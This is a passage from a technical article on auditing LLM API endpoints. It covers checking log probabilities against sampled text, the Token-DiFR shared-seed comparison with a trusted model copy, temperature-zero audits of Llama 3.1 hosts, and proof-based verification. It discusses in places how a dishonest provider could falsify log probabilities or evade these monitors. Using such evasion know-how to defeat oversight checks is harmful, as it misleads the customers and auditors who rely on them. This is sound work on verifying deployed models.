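OpenAI's support for log probabilities is inconsistent. In users' tests reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned values for up to five tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed when a user asked for more than one. A later post says GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), a study of what influences AI agents' choices, obtained usable values from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The other closed endpoints in the study rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

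A monitor that relies on log probabilities can suddenly lose its source of data if the provider stops returning them. Running B3IT alongside it costs little and lets monitoring continue where border inputs are available.

The tester also depends on the provider to report the numbers correctly, but can check them against the text. Suppose an endpoint reports a log probability of −0.69 for a token, which means a probability of about 50%. If the tester samples at a temperature of 1, with no rule that excludes unlikely tokens, the token should come up in about half of the answers. If it comes up in only 30 of 100, the numbers and the text don't match, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries.

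### Shared seeds

Random sampling hides small changes because many different answers are acceptable. If the tester knows the random numbers the provider used, almost all of those answers can be ruled out. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compare an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, token by token.

Their method, Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), relies on how most modern serving software picks a token. The software draws a random number gᵢ for each token i from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the highest total

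zᵢ + T × gᵢ

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. This gives each token exactly the probability in the usual temperature formula. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so a tester with the seed can reproduce them.

The table shows one step at a temperature of 1 with two possible tokens, A and B.

| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
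| Random number from the seed | 0.2 | 1.5 | |
| Score in the trusted copy | 2.0 | 1.0 | |
| Total in the trusted copy | 2.2 | 2.5 | B |
| Score in a quantized copy | 2.2 | 0.8 | |
| Total in the quantized copy | 2.4 | 2.3 | A |

Without the seed, the tester would learn almost nothing from an answer of A, because the genuine model chooses A 73% of the time. With the seed, the tester knows that the right answer is B. If the endpoint returns A instead, the size of the error is the gap between the two totals in the trusted copy, here 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3. If it returns B, the error is zero.

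The tester sends a prompt with a chosen seed, then runs the prompt and the returned answer through the trusted copy. This takes less compute than generating the answer, because the copy can process the whole answer in one pass. The tester then caps the largest errors, averages all of them, and compares the result with the errors from acceptable configurations.

That comparison is necessary because tokens don't always match, even when the provider is honest. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% matched, and the exceptions came from rounding differences, which affect every test of this kind. Small changes to the configuration often left more than 95% of tokens the same, so the tester has to combine evidence from many tokens.

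The tests covered three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table below shows the AUC scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. "Cache" refers to the model's stored intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cache in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
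| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

At $12 per million tokens, 300 tokens of output cost less than half a cent, though the tester must also pay to run the trusted copy.

The scores are worse at the strict thresholds that a monitor needs. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the score with 300 tokens is 0.98 for 4-bit weights but only 0.59 for the 8-bit cache. The score for the temperature change remains at chance even with 10,000 tokens. Much of this weakness came from differences between two types of chip, because the researchers treated both as acceptable. When the trusted copy ran on the same hardware and software as the endpoint, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change.

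The tester also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Running the same Qwen model in Hugging Face's software produced errors about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, and Karvonen and colleagues left that setup out of their main baseline. The difference counts as a finding if the log's rules require an entry for new serving software, and as noise if they don't.

Token-DiFR could be especially useful for gradual rollouts. An MMD test could need millions of answers to detect a change that reaches 0.8% of requests. Token-DiFR would probably need only a few hundred, if a single long answer contains enough evidence to be judged separately. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments drew tokens from many answers at once and don't give false-alarm rates low enough for hundreds of separate tests.

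The method can be used on ordinary random sampling only if the provider lets customers set the seed and the tester knows exactly how the software turns that seed into random numbers. For open-source programs such as vLLM, that procedure is public. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a smaller model draft the tokens.

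Without a seed, the tester can use the trusted copy to calculate the average log probability of the returned tokens. For changes such as quantization, this takes 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR, and a dishonest provider could defeat it more easily. But it detects the small temperature change that Token-DiFR missed.

The tester can also set the temperature to zero, so there are no random numbers to share. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Results from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with their advertised precision. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. At Cerebras and DeepInfra, an older prompt template with an older system prompt probably explained much of the gap, so the test had found a difference in the system layer. A check at temperature zero is good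 at catching honest mistakes, but it provides less evidence about requests at other temperatures if the provider is dishonest.

A provider can go further and make its service fully repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper about its own system, reports that two machines with the same type of chip gave identical results in all 10,000 runs. With a different type of chip, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. Exact comparison therefore works only if the tester has the same type of chip as the provider.

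### Which checks remain independent?

A check that needs the provider's help can still be independent, as long as the tester doesn't have to trust the provider's claims about the configuration. The table applies this standard.

| Check | Help needed from the provider | What the tester takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| MMD or B3IT | Ordinary answers | That testers get the same service as other customers |
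| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | The same, and that the numbers are genuine |
| Token-DiFR, open weights | A seed setting and a known sampling method | That testers get the same service as other customers |
| Token-DiFR, closed weights | The same, and access to the weights | The same, and that these are the logged weights |

Token-DiFR with open weights is about as independent as a text test, although it needs more help from the provider. The tester chooses the seed, runs a copy of the model and compares the outputs, so the provider can affect the result only through the answers it returns. Log probability tracking is less independent, but comparing the log probabilities with the returned text limits how far the provider could falsify them unnoticed. Any provider can withdraw either kind of help, so even an independent test may not remain available.

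Outsiders can't use Token-DiFR on closed models. The provider could run it internally or give an auditor controlled access to the weights. If the log included a hash of the weights, the auditor could confirm that the weights provided match the log entry. The auditor should still collect the answers through an ordinary account, or the check would cover only what the provider chose to hand over.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a more sensitive method, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer. This method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. The record shows that the right model could have processed the text, but not that the model's normal sampling produced it. A provider that used a cheaper model would still have to run the right one to create a valid record, so it would save no money.

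*Trust from afar* proposes a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. The proof would show that the answer came from a model the provider had committed to in advance, without revealing the weights. If other customers' answers came with proofs too, the tester would no longer have to assume that test queries reach the same model as everyone else's. Generating the proofs still takes far too long for a live service. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.
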